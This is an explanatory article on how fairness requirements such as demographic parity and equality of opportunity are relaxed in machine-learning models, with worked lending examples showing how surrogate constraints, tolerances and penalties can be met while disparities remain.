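# When a relaxed fairness constraint stops meaning anything

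## What does it mean to relax a parity requirement?

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place at university. A parity requirement is a rule that some measure of such a model's decisions, such as the acceptance rate, must be equal across groups of people. Regulators, companies and researchers use these rules to limit discrimination by race, sex and similar attributes.

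Developers seldom impose a parity requirement exactly. They usually relax it, replacing it with a requirement that is weaker or easier to work with. They may allow a small difference between the groups, penalize differences during training, use a simpler formula, or require parity only at certain points. Parity is often unusable without relaxation, but the original, unequal model may already meet the relaxed requirement.

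### Two parity requirements and one bank

Demographic parity is the requirement that a model's outputs be distributed alike in every group. When the output is a yes or a no, this comes down to equal acceptance rates:

P(accept | group A) = P(accept | group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed an alternative that takes the true outcome into account. Equality of opportunity is the requirement that people who truly belong to the positive class (in lending, those who would repay) be accepted at equal rates in every group:

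P(accept | group A, would repay) = P(accept | group B, would repay)

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans with no fairness requirement, and 100 people from each of two groups then apply. This model is the baseline model for measuring the effect of any later requirement.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted | 50 | 30 |
| Accepted and would repay | 45 | 24 |

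The parity gap is the measured difference between groups in the quantity that should be equal under parity. For demographic parity, it is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. For equality of opportunity, the bank compares 45 out of 60 with 24 out of 40, which gives 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software toolkit for measuring fairness, defines the demographic parity gap for more than two groups as the highest acceptance rate minus the lowest.

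A bank with perfect foresight would accept only the 60 applicants in one group and the 40 in the other who repay. Its equality of opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would still be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity. They also point out that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. The argument for demographic parity is that the data may not be trustworthy. Equality of opportunity depends on recorded outcomes as labels, and as Fairlearn notes, those labels may be worth little if they reflect past discrimination.

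Many models produce a score instead of a decision. Demographic parity then requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, so that for every cut-off z, the same share of each group scores at least z. Parity for yes/no decisions is the special case of a single cut-off. Fairlearn also describes parity in terms of the groups' average scores. Comparing averages is a weaker check, because two groups can have the same average and still differ widely in the share that reaches the cut-off for a loan.

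### Why exact parity is rare

One reason to relax parity is accuracy. If the bank with perfect foresight must accept both groups at the same rate and takes 50 people from each, it turns away 10 good borrowers in group A and lends to 10 future defaulters in group B, making 20 wrong decisions out of 200. No other common rate does better. The loss of accuracy grows with the difference in outcomes between the groups, and Hardt and colleagues write that demographic parity "often cripples the utility" of a model. Parity is even more demanding for scores. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue that full parity constrains parts of the distribution that may have no bearing on the fairness concern, and can force heavy distortions even when the disparity is confined to one part of the distribution.

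A parity requirement can also hurt borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a lender whose loans raise the credit scores of people who repay and lower the scores of people who default. It shows that, in some settings, equal acceptance rates reduce the disadvantaged group's average score while equality of opportunity does not.

Exact parity is also impossible to confirm on finite data. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates the definitions with a hiring example in which a model accepts 4 of 7 men and 2 of 5 women. The two rates can be equal only if the model accepts everyone or no one, because no other fraction with denominator 7 equals a fraction with denominator 5. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, make the same point about equalised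 odds, which is stricter than equality of opportunity because it also requires equal acceptance rates among people who would default. They observe that if each outcome class contains two people from one group and three from the other, the rates match only for a perfect predictor or a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same output.

Larger samples remove the arithmetic obstacle and leave a statistical one. Equal rates in a sample almost never mean exactly equal rates in the population, so Woodworth and colleagues replace the exact question with an approximate one and ask how many people a test needs in order to tell a model with no gap from a model with a gap of at least α. Their sufficient number is

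n > 16 · log(32/δ) / (α² · p)

where δ is the permitted chance of error and p is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the bank's case p is 0.2. For a gap of 0.10 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives roughly 52,000 applicants, and halving the gap multiplies the figure by four. This is a worst-case bound and a smaller sample may do. But no sample, however large, certifies a gap of exactly zero.

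The remaining difficulty is training. A typical classifier computes a score f(x) for each applicant x and accepts when the score is above zero. The parity gap is therefore a difference between two averages of a step function, which is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for anyone else. A slight change in the model's parameters usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the gap doesn't change. When one applicant does cross, the acceptance rate jumps by one hundredth. Most training methods follow a slope, and here the slope is zero almost everywhere. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, name this as the main obstacle to using the true gap directly. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, stress that the constraint is also non-convex, which makes the best permitted model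 hard to find.

### Four ways to loosen the requirement

**A tolerance.** The developer chooses a number ε, the largest parity gap that the relaxed requirement allows, and looks for the most accurate model within it. With L(f) for the prediction error of a model f, the problem is

minimise L(f) subject to |gap(f)| ≤ ε

This is a hard constraint, so it excludes any model with a gap above ε, however accurate. Setting ε = 0 restores exact parity. For the bank with perfect foresight, a tolerance of 0.10 cuts wrong decisions from 20 to 10.

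Parity can also be relaxed as a ratio. Makhlouf and colleagues require one group's acceptance rate divided by the other's to be at least 1 − ε, which corresponds to the four-fifths rule of American employment law when ε = 0.2. The baseline model above would fail, with a ratio of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. For scores, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, limit the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far scores must move to make two distributions match) between every pair of groups. They contrast this absolute tolerance with earlier work by Chzhen and Schreuder, who measured improvement relative to the unfairness of the unconstrained model. A baseline model can meet an absolute tolerance unchanged, but it cannot meet a requirement to halve its own gap unless that gap is already zero.

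**A penalty.** Here the developer excludes nothing and adds a term to the training objective that grows with the parity gap:

minimise L(f) + λ · U(f)

U(f) measures the unfairness of the model, and the penalty weight λ sets how much it counts. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) studies this form for scores. When λ is zero, the solution is the baseline model, and as λ grows without limit, the solution approaches exact parity. The paper also shows that who is left with a gap, and how large it is, depends on whether the penalty uses Wasserstein distance or total variation distance, which measures only how much of two distributions fails to overlap.

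With a hard constraint, the developer sets the gap and finds out how much accuracy is lost, whereas a penalty sets only the weight of the gap relative to accuracy, and the developer learns the resulting gap after training. For the bank with perfect foresight, reducing the gap from 0.20 to some smaller value g makes a share (0.20 − g)/2 of all decisions wrong. If a penalty of λ · g is added to that share, the total is lowest with the gap left at 0.20 for any λ below 0.5, and with the gap closed completely for any λ above 0.5. No weight makes a gap of 0.10 the single best choice. Adding a fairness term with λ = 0.4 to the training objective therefore changes none of the bank's decisions. Real models respond less abruptly, and the two forms often lead to similar conclusions. For example, Liu and colleagues repeated their lending analysis with a penalty in place of the constraint and reached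 qualitatively the same findings.

To get around the step function, the developer optimises a **surrogate**, an easier formula that replaces the true parity gap. Padh and colleagues describe several. The linear surrogate replaces the step function with the score f(x), so training compares average scores instead of acceptance rates. Another version uses the smaller of f(x) and zero. They propose a smooth curve, tanh(c · max(0, f(x))). Increasing the constant c brings the curve closer to the step but makes its slopes harder to train on.

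**Parity in places.** The developer can keep equality exact but require it only at some points. Charpentier and colleagues choose a short list of cut-offs z₁, …, z_M and target shares ℓ₁, …, ℓ_M, and require

P(f(x) ≤ z_m | group s) = ℓ_m for every group s and every m

They argue that people outside research already state fairness requirements this way. Pay-transparency rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom call for medians and quartiles, and lending audits measure approval rates at the cut-offs in use. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) treats a similar case, in which the groups' score distributions must match only beyond a threshold. A requirement can also restrict which groups are compared. If it covers women and men, and separately married and single people, it does not directly limit how single women are treated. Makhlouf and colleagues discuss this problem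 as fairness gerrymandering.

Developers often combine these devices. For example, the methods that Lohaus and colleagues examine place a tolerance on a surrogate computed from a training sample, so three approximations separate the number the developer checks from the gap in the population.

### When a guarantee is empty

An empty guarantee is a relaxed requirement that can be met while the disparity it was meant to limit remains large or unchanged. Empty guarantees take three forms, which need different repairs.

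The simplest case is an inactive constraint, one that the baseline model already meets. If the bank sets its tolerance at 0.25, the model in the table already complies, since its gap is 0.20, and imposing the requirement changes no decision. Even a small ε can fail to protect a group if it is stated in joint probabilities, that is, as shares of all applicants instead of shares within each group. Woodworth and colleagues warn against this. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the creditworthy members of a minority make up 0.5% of all applicants. The bank could then treat those people as badly as it liked and still comply. Their remedy is to compare rates within each group, as the two definitions above do.

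In other cases, the model satisfies the surrogate constraint but violates the true parity requirement. Suppose that in group A 50 applicants score +0.6 and 50 score −0.6, while in group B 30 score +1.4 and 70 score −0.6. Both groups average zero, so the linear surrogate measures no gap between them. But the bank accepts everyone who scores above zero, so it accepts half of group A and 30% of group B. Tightening the tolerance would not help, because the surrogate gap is already zero.

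The third form arises when only the constant predictor complies, or no model does. A bank that refuses everybody has a parity gap of zero under either definition, but it gets 100 of the 200 decisions wrong, against 42 for the baseline model. No bank would run such a model, and if the requirement permits nothing better, the bank will probably drop it or loosen it until the old model passes. One protection is to report the constant predictor's error beside that of the fair model. Generali Lince and colleagues do this for two standard datasets, with a mean squared error of 0.0101 for predicting law students' grades and 0.055 for predicting communities' crime rates. A model that reaches parity with an error close to those figures predicts little better than a constant. Where no model complies, a theorem about all compliant models is true but useless, and Lohaus and colleagues found this defect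 in one published method that came with a formal guarantee.

Few dispute that some relaxation is needed. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that, with a small margin of error, large sets of models can satisfy three fairness constraints at once in settings where theory rules out satisfying them exactly. Lohaus and colleagues object to relaxations that have no known relation to the true gap and are adopted because they are easy to optimise. They show that a model can satisfy such relaxations and still be very unfair. The two positions are compatible because a narrow tolerance on the true gap excludes models that a developer might otherwise have deployed, while a relaxation chosen because it is easy to optimise may exclude none of them.

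## Can a model satisfy the relaxed formula and still be unfair?

A model can satisfy a surrogate constraint exactly and still accept one group at three times the rate of the other. Lohaus and colleagues showed in 2020 how this happens in four methods then in use. Later work has repaired some of the defects they found, but their analysis is still a good starting point because most of it needs only arithmetic.

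### Averages in place of counts

The true gap compares averages of a step function, which counts 1 for each accepted applicant and 0 for the rest. Zafar and colleagues in 2017, and Donini and colleagues in 2018, used the linear surrogate, which averages the scores themselves:

linear surrogate(f) = average of f(x) in group A − average of f(x) in group B

Zafar's group wrote the formula as a covariance between group membership and score. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* that this covariance is the difference between the groups' average scores multiplied by a constant that depends only on group sizes. The two methods therefore use the same surrogate. It is attractive because the constraint is convex for standard models, so a training algorithm can find the best permitted model.

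The cost is that the cut-off drops out of the formula. Take four applicants from each group.

| | Scores | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.6 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Group B | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

The surrogate gap is 0 even though the true gap is 50 percentage points, because extreme scores cancel modest ones in the average. In group A, one very low score cancels three scores that are just high enough for acceptance. In group B, one very high score cancels three that are just too low.

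Now add the same constant b to every score. Each group's average rises by b, so

(average in A + b) − (average in B + b) = average in A − average in B

and the surrogate stays the same for every b. This constant is the model's intercept. It has a large effect on who gets a loan, because raising it moves more people above zero.

| Added to every score | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | True gap (points) | Surrogate gap |
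|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0% | 25% | −25 | 0 |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | +50 | 0 |
| +0.4 | 75% | 100% | −25 | 0 |
| +0.7 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With 0.7 added, the true gap is also zero, but only because the bank accepts everybody. All four models satisfy a constraint on the linear surrogate equally well, so the accuracy term alone determines which one is selected. Lohaus and colleagues prove the same result for both published versions of the formula. They illustrate it on 600 artificial data points, where sliding a straight decision boundary sideways changes the true gap but not the surrogate.

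The surrogate also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 divides the surrogate by 100 but changes no decision, so a tolerance of 0.05 on average scores doesn't correspond to any particular difference in acceptance rates.

Other researchers had noticed the mismatch. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, give an example with a surrogate gap of 0 and a true gap of 0.25, and conclude that a model trained this way carries no fairness guarantee. Donini's group did offer a guarantee, of the form

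|gap(f)| ≤ |linear surrogate(f)| + Δ

where Δ must be large enough to cover the average mismatch between the scores and the decisions. The condition on Δ is non-convex, so their training procedure does not enforce it. They check it once they have a trained model. As Lohaus and colleagues point out, the developer can by then compute the true gap directly and has no need of the bound.

### Why flexible models satisfy it so easily

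Suppose each group has 100 applicants and group A's average score is 0.1 higher than group B's. Adding 10 to the score of one group B applicant whom the bank already accepts raises group B's average by 0.1. This reduces the surrogate gap to zero without changing any decision.

A simple linear model can rarely satisfy the relaxed formula and still be unfair, because each coefficient affects the scores of many applicants at once. A flexible model can raise or lower a few scores almost independently of the rest, and training favors such changes because they satisfy the constraint with very little loss of accuracy.

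Lohaus and colleagues tested this on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The two groups are men and women. The model scores a person by similarity to people in the training data. It measures similarity with the rbf kernel, which makes the influence of each training example fade with distance, so the model can fit closely around individual points. They trained it on 1,000 records while varying the tolerance on the linear surrogate and the strength of regularisation, which is a penalty on complicated models.

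Changing the tolerance affected the true gap in acceptance rates only when regularisation was strong enough to keep the model simple. A developer who tightened the fairness setting on a flexible model would have seen the surrogate improve and the gap remain. Regularisation strength did control the gap, but developers normally choose it to prevent overfitting.

In the full experiment on Adult, the flexible model without any fairness requirement had a surrogate gap of 0.52 and a true gap of 0.21 on test data. With Zafar's constraint set to exact equality, the surrogate gap fell to 0.02, but the true gap fell only to 0.20.

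Models without much flexibility also produce extreme scores. Yao and colleagues trained ordinary logistic classifiers and counted the people whose scores lay unusually far from the cut-off. These people made up 7.6% of the test set in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants, and 0.8% in a bank marketing dataset. Nearly all of them were on the accepted side. A few such people can dominate a group's average score, although each counts only once in the group's acceptance rate.

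Simple models can also satisfy the relaxed formula and still be unfair. A linear model was trained to predict who is smiling in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Zafar's constraint reduced the model's surrogate gap from 0.51 to 0.02, but the true gap between women and men fell only from 0.25 to 0.21.

### Curved surrogates and two-sided bounds

Zafar's group also proposed a surrogate that follows the step function more closely. It replaces f(x) with min(0, f(x)), so every accepted applicant counts as zero and every rejected applicant counts by how far their score falls below the cut-off. High scores can no longer distort the average, and the intercept now affects the constraint.

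This surrogate also fails on the eight applicants. In group A only the score of −0.6 counts, which gives an average of −0.15 over the group's four applicants. In group B the three scores of −0.2 count, which also gives an average of −0.15 over four applicants. The surrogate gap is again zero, while the true gap is still 50 points. The constraint is also harder to use, because it subtracts one curved function from another. This makes training a convex-concave problem, and the algorithm may settle on a model far from the best one permitted. Lohaus and colleagues found that the curved surrogate tracked the true gap better than the linear one on their artificial data but was still inaccurate for most models.

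Wu and colleagues tried to enclose the true gap between two formulas. They start from the identity

gap(f) = P(accept | group A) + P(reject | group B) − 1

and replace each step with a function that always lies above it, or with one that always lies below it. One pair they proposed gives

upper(f) = average of max(0, 1 + f(x)) in A + average of max(0, 1 − f(x)) in B − 1

lower(f) = average of min(1, f(x)) in A + average of min(1, −f(x)) in B − 1

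The true gap always lies between the upper and lower values. If a model could have an upper value of 0.05 and a lower value of −0.05, its true gap would be at most 5 points. Both constraints are convex, so using them together appears to keep training easy while guaranteeing a limit on the true gap.

The bounds are too far apart. For the eight applicants, the upper value is 1 and the lower value is −1. Every possible gap lies in that range, so the bounds give no information. The two values are at least 2 apart for any model, because max(0, 1 + t) exceeds min(1, t) by at least 1 for every number t. They therefore cannot both lie within 0.05 of zero.

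Wu's method converts a developer's tolerance before applying it to these formulas, using the worst gaps that the chosen type of model can produce. When Lohaus and colleagues tried this on their artificial data, no model satisfied both constraints for any equal pair of tolerances up to 1.13. With a tolerance of zero in one direction, no model complied until the tolerance in the other direction exceeded 1.95. Because two acceptance rates can differ by at most 1, any equal pair of tolerances on this dataset either excluded every model or was too wide to exclude any gap.

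### SearchFair: measure the true gap and adjust

The remedy that Lohaus and colleagues propose, called SearchFair, still trains with a surrogate but does not rely on its value. The method minimises

L(f) + λ · R(f) + β · Ω(f)

where L is the prediction error, Ω is the regularisation term and R is a convex approximation of the signed parity gap. A signed gap is positive when the model favours group A and negative when it favours group B. Most fairness penalties use the absolute value, so that a gap in either direction is costly. SearchFair leaves the absolute value out, which keeps the problem convex.

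Nothing in a signed penalty keeps the gap between the groups from passing zero. As λ grows, the model's advantage for group A usually shrinks and then turns into an advantage for group B. If the gap changes smoothly with λ, it must be zero at some value in between.

The paper's main theorem establishes this continuity. The regularisation term makes the objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate. Each λ then has exactly one best model, and a small change in λ moves that model only slightly. If hardly anyone scores exactly zero, a small change in the model moves few people across the cut-off, so the acceptance rates also change gradually. By contrast, the gap for the bank with perfect foresight jumped straight from 0.20 to zero.

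The rest of the method is a binary search:

1. Train one model with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, and measure the true gap of each.
2. If the two gaps have opposite signs, train a model with λ halfway between.
3. Measure its true gap, and keep the half of the interval whose two ends still have opposite signs.
4. Repeat, then return whichever of the two remaining models has the smaller gap.

Ten rounds were enough in the experiments, and they locate λ to within about a thousandth. For R, the method uses one of Wu's bounds, which is far too loose to certify anything but here only has to change the sign of the gap. If both ends of the range favour the same group, the search cannot begin, and the developer has to change the range or the surrogate.

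The theorem is about the gap in the whole population, but the algorithm measures it in a sample, so the guarantee holds only up to sampling error. The theorem also does not guarantee that the model is accurate. A separate theorem gives conditions under which a fair and accurate model exists, but a given dataset may not meet them.

### What the experiments found

On six datasets, Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with five alternatives: the linear surrogates of Zafar's and Donini's groups, a non-convex optimisation method by Cotter and colleagues, a model with no fairness requirement, and the constant predictor. All the fairness methods aimed for exact parity, and none of the models received the group attribute as an input. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and reported averages on test data.

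The table gives their demographic parity results for the flexible model. Each cell shows the true gap, followed by the error rate in brackets.

| Dataset | No requirement | Zafar's linear surrogate | SearchFair | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.21 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.18) | 0.01 (0.24) | 0 (0.24) |
| CelebA | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.01 (0.17) | 0 (0.48) |
| Dutch census | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.02 (0.23) | 0 (0.48) |
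| COMPAS | 0.20 (0.32) | 0.12 (0.35) | 0.07 (0.40) | 0 (0.46) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.67 (0.14) | 0.45 (0.20) | 0.02 (0.32) | 0 (0.34) |
| German Credit | 0.05 (0.25) | 0.06 (0.25) | 0.05 (0.25) | 0 (0.29) |

SearchFair left a smaller gap than the linear surrogate in every row, and the difference was clear on five of the six datasets. The exception was German Credit, which has only 300 test records and had a small gap to begin with. Cotter's method, which the table omits, did about as well as SearchFair.

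The last column matters as much as the gaps. On CelebA, SearchFair nearly removed the disparity and raised the error from 15% to 17%, still far below a constant predictor's 48%, so the model is both fair and useful. On Adult, its error was the same as the constant predictor's. With a linear model, all the fairness methods on Adult had a gap of zero and an error of 24%, which means they had learned to give practically everyone the same answer. The linear surrogate therefore looks successful in that experiment even though it produced a worthless model. The results on Communities and Crime are similar, though less extreme.

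Enforcing equality of opportunity increased error less on Adult. SearchFair reduced the flexible model's gap from 0.24 to 0.05, with an error of 20%, compared with 18% without a fairness requirement.

The surrogate can also exclude fair models. SearchFair's linear model on CelebA had a true gap of 0.02 and a linear surrogate gap of 0.42. A developer who required a surrogate gap below 0.1 would have rejected this model and could have accepted Zafar's model, which had a surrogate gap of 0.02 but a true gap of 0.21.

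One part of the experimental design favours SearchFair. For every method, the researchers chose the remaining settings, such as the strength of regularisation, by accuracy alone. In a further test, they used a procedure from Donini's group, which discards settings with less than 90% of the best accuracy and then picks the one with the smallest true gap. The linear surrogates then matched SearchFair on most datasets, but still failed for the linear model on CelebA.

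Lohaus and colleagues object that this procedure makes it unclear whether fairness comes from the surrogate or from the choice of settings. A bank that only wants a fair model may not mind. The assurance of fairness comes from measuring the true gap and using it to select the model, which is how both SearchFair and the improved baselines reached small gaps.

### Better convex formulas and their limits

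The 2020 experiments used small models and the surrogates then available. Researchers have since looked for convex formulas that stay closer to the true gap. In *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk start from an exact description. They give each person a switch for each cut-off, equal to 1 if the person's score is above it and 0 if not. The parity gap is then a difference between the groups' average switch values. Finding the best model is extremely slow when every switch must be exactly 0 or 1, so the usual shortcut is to allow any value in between.

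The obvious version of this shortcut sets every switch to one half, which removes the fairness requirement altogether. Both groups then have the same average, so the calculated gap is zero and the baseline model receives no penalty, however large λ is. Deza and colleagues prove that this makes the relaxed problem no better than ordinary regression that ignores fairness.

The stronger version of the formula penalizes partial switches. When a switch is at one half, the formula treats the prediction as the average of two values, one on each side of the cut-off, and counts the prediction error of both. Suppose the cut-off is 0, the true outcome is 0.6 and the model predicts exactly 0.6. With the switch at 1, the squared error is zero. With the switch at one half, one of the two values can be no higher than 0, so the other must be at least 1.2 to keep the average at 0.6. Each is then at least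 0.6 away from the true outcome, so the squared error is at least 0.36. Partial switches can therefore no longer hide the baseline model's gap without increasing the error.

With this formula, a problem with 2,000 records takes about five seconds to solve. The formula still tends to underestimate the true gap, so the researchers recommend a second stage that adjusts one coefficient at a time and calculates the gap exactly. The original problem, which uses on/off switches, remains very hard to solve beyond about 100 records.

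A result from November 2026 puts the linear surrogate in a better light. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, consider a developer who trains on a prediction loss combined with a signed fairness surrogate of weight λ. They ask when the model that minimises this combination also makes the best decisions for the true combination of errors and disparity. The answer depends on the slopes of the formulas at a score of zero. For demographic parity, one of the conditions is

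L₊′(0) − L₋′(0) = S_A′(0) − S_B′(0)

Here L₊ and L₋ are the losses for people in the positive and negative classes, and S_A and S_B are the fairness terms for the two groups. For the logistic loss, the left side is −½ − ½ = −1. In Zafar's covariance formula, the slopes for the two groups are p − 1 and p, where p is group A's share of the population, so the right side is also −1. This pair also meets the remaining conditions. If the slopes don't match, training can effectively use a different λ from the one the developer chose.

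So the linear surrogate can lead to the right decisions and can also equal zero when the gap is 50 points. These findings are compatible because they apply to different settings. Song and colleagues describe the exact minimiser of the whole objective, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model. The prediction loss then determines each person's score, so the model cannot satisfy the surrogate with a few extreme scores. Lohaus's group examined what can be inferred from the surrogate's value about a model trained on a finite sample.

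The 2026 result also does not determine the size of the gap. The best trade-off for a given λ may include a large disparity, or one in the opposite direction, so the developer still has to measure it. And λ has an upper limit that depends on the data. Above that limit, the objective has no minimum, because pushing some people's scores ever higher or lower reduces the fairness term faster than it increases the logistic loss.

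Recent papers still use average scores. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (October 2026) penalises differences in group averages, but states that equal averages do not imply equal decision rates and that lowering the penalty may not lower the true gap. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) guarantees fairness for expected values in neural networks. For rates of positive decisions, it notes that convex surrogates guarantee only a proxy for demographic parity.

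### Does a small value bound the true gap?

A surrogate passes this test if keeping its value below ε guarantees that the true gap is below some known limit, and if that limit becomes small when ε does. Both of Zafar's formulas fail because the eight applicants are a counterexample to each. In practice, useful models must also be able to reach a small value, and Wu's bounds fail this requirement.

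The surrogates that come closest to passing are smooth curves that stay between 0 and 1, as the step does. Yao and colleagues use the sigmoid

φ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wt))

where a larger w gives a steeper curve. Suppose that φ is within γ of the correct decision for everyone: at least 1 − γ for each accepted applicant and at most γ for each rejected one. Each group's average of φ is then within γ of its acceptance rate. The difference between the groups can be wrong by at most twice that amount, so

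|gap(f)| ≤ ε + 2γ

whenever the surrogate gap is at most ε.

Two papers give limits on the true gap that are tighter than ε + 2γ and do not hold. Yao and colleagues give ε/2 + γ, and Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, give ε + γ. If a bank accepts everyone in group A with φ = 0.9 and rejects everyone in group B with φ = 0.1, the surrogate gap is 0.8, γ is 0.1 and the true gap is 1. With ε = 0.8, the two papers' limits are 0.5 and 0.9, while ε + 2γ is exactly 1. Correcting the constants does not change the main conclusion that a small surrogate gap implies a small true gap when γ is small.

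The curve must stay between 0 and 1 and also be steep compared with the scores. The sigmoid gives these results for the eight applicants, whose true gap is 0.50.

| Steepness w | Surrogate gap | γ | Limit on the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.50 | below 0.0001 | 0.50 |

The surrogate reflects almost none of the disparity at w = 1 and is practically equal to the true gap at w = 50. But a steeper curve is harder to train on, as with the tanh curve of Padh and colleagues.

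Khatti and colleagues tested whether training still works. They trained neural networks on Adult and on a set of law school records, with a minimum on the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's acceptance rate divided by the highest acceptance rate of any group. With an ordinary sigmoid, the trained models fell well short of the required ratio. After they made the curve 50 times steeper, the actual ratio closely matched the required one. A smoothed version of a straight ramp from 0 to 1 came close to the target even before steepening.

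With a required ratio of 0.9 on Adult, the paper's model was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a constant predictor. So near-parity on Adult does not always require a useless model. However, these networks had many more inputs than the models of 2020, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrogate. The figures come from training data, and the paper reports similar ones for test data. An average training run on Adult took 380 minutes on a laptop with the smoothed ramp and 149 minutes with the covariance formula.

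The guarantee still depends on how many scores lie near the cut-off. For an applicant right at the cut-off, φ is about one half however steep the curve is, so it differs from the actual decision, which is 0 or 1, by about one half. If 10 of the 100 applicants in each group are that close, they can add 0.05 to the error in each group's rate and 0.10 to the limit on the gap. A developer who reports a surrogate gap of 0.02 therefore also needs to report how many people score near the cut-off.

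## Which gaps does each penalty remove, and which does it leave?

A surrogate can be zero while one group fares far worse than the other. The penalties in this section avoid this problem because they measure the distance between the groups' full sets of scores, which is zero only when the sets match. But any relaxed requirement leaves some distance, and the choice of formula determines who is left with it. One formula halves everyone's gap, while another gives most people exact parity and leaves the rest with their full original gap.

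### Comparing scores rank by rank

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100. To compare two groups, sort each group's scores and match people by rank, lowest with lowest and median with median. The quantile gap is the difference between the two groups' scores at the same within-group rank:

gap(u) = Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)

Here Q_A(u) is the score at rank u in group A, so Q_A(0.5) is the group's median. The example below has two groups of equal size, and each column represents a fifth of each group.

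| | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 51 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 100 |
| Group B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Quantile gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

A Wasserstein distance condenses these gaps into one number. Its general definition considers every way of pairing members of one group with members of the other and takes the pairing with the smallest differences. For scores on a line, pairing by rank is always a best choice, so Wang and colleagues write the distances directly in terms of the quantile gap:

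W₁ = average of |gap(u)| over all ranks

W₂ = square root of the average of gap(u)²

W∞ = largest |gap(u)|

The subscript is the order of the distance, and a higher order gives large gaps more influence. In the example, W₁ is 20/5 = 4, W₂ is √(130/5) ≈ 5.1 and W∞ is 10.

Total variation distance counts only whether paired scores differ, and not by how much. It is the smallest possible share of pairs with unequal scores, which is the same as

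TV = ½ · sum over all scores y of |P(f(x) = y | group A) − P(f(x) = y | group B)|

with an integral in place of the sum when scores are continuous. No score in the table occurs in both groups, so the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible value. It would still be 1 if every gap were a hundredth of a point. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, call this extreme sensitivity to small changes the measure's major drawback.

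For yes/no decisions, the choice of distance hardly matters. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that a Wasserstein measure of fairness is equivalent to the ordinary parity gap in this case. For the bank that accepted 50% of one group and 30% of the other, the gap of 0.20 determines all three distances: W₁ = 0.20, TV = 0.20 and W₂ = √0.20 ≈ 0.45.

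The distances differ when the outputs are scores. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) measures disparity across all cut-offs, because parity at one does not guarantee parity at another. W₁ is the area between the two groups' acceptance-rate curves, plotted against the cut-off. In the example, the difference in acceptance rates averages 4 percentage points over cut-offs from 0 to 100. Most cut-offs give no difference, but a cut-off of 95 gives a difference of 20 points because it admits the top fifth of group A and nobody from group B.

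### Four ways to close a gap

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues worked out the most accurate way to meet a tolerance on each Wasserstein distance, for two groups and squared prediction error. They assume that the model knows each person's group. Their solution rests on an identity. Let r_A and r_B be the groups' shares of the population, and consider changing the two scores at one rank. Then

r_A · (change in A's score)² + r_B · (change in B's score)² = (change in weighted average)² + r_A · r_B · (change in gap)²

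The left side is the added error. Changing the weighted average of the two scores adds error without helping parity, so the best model keeps it fixed. The remaining task is to find gaps that meet the tolerance ε and stay as close as possible to the original ones. If the baseline model already meets the tolerance, nothing changes. Otherwise the answer depends on the order of the distance:

- Order 2 multiplies every gap by the same factor, ε/W₂.
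- Order 1 subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets any gap smaller than that amount to zero.
- Order infinity caps every gap at ε and leaves smaller gaps unchanged.

These rules follow from how each distance weights the gaps. With order 1, removing a point of gap lowers the distance by the same amount at every rank. Because error is squared, each further point removed from a gap adds more error than the last, so the best model reduces all gaps equally until the small ones reach zero. With order 2, large gaps count for more, which exactly offsets the extra error from reducing them by more. With order infinity, only the largest gap counts. Under all three rules, no one overtakes another member of the same group.

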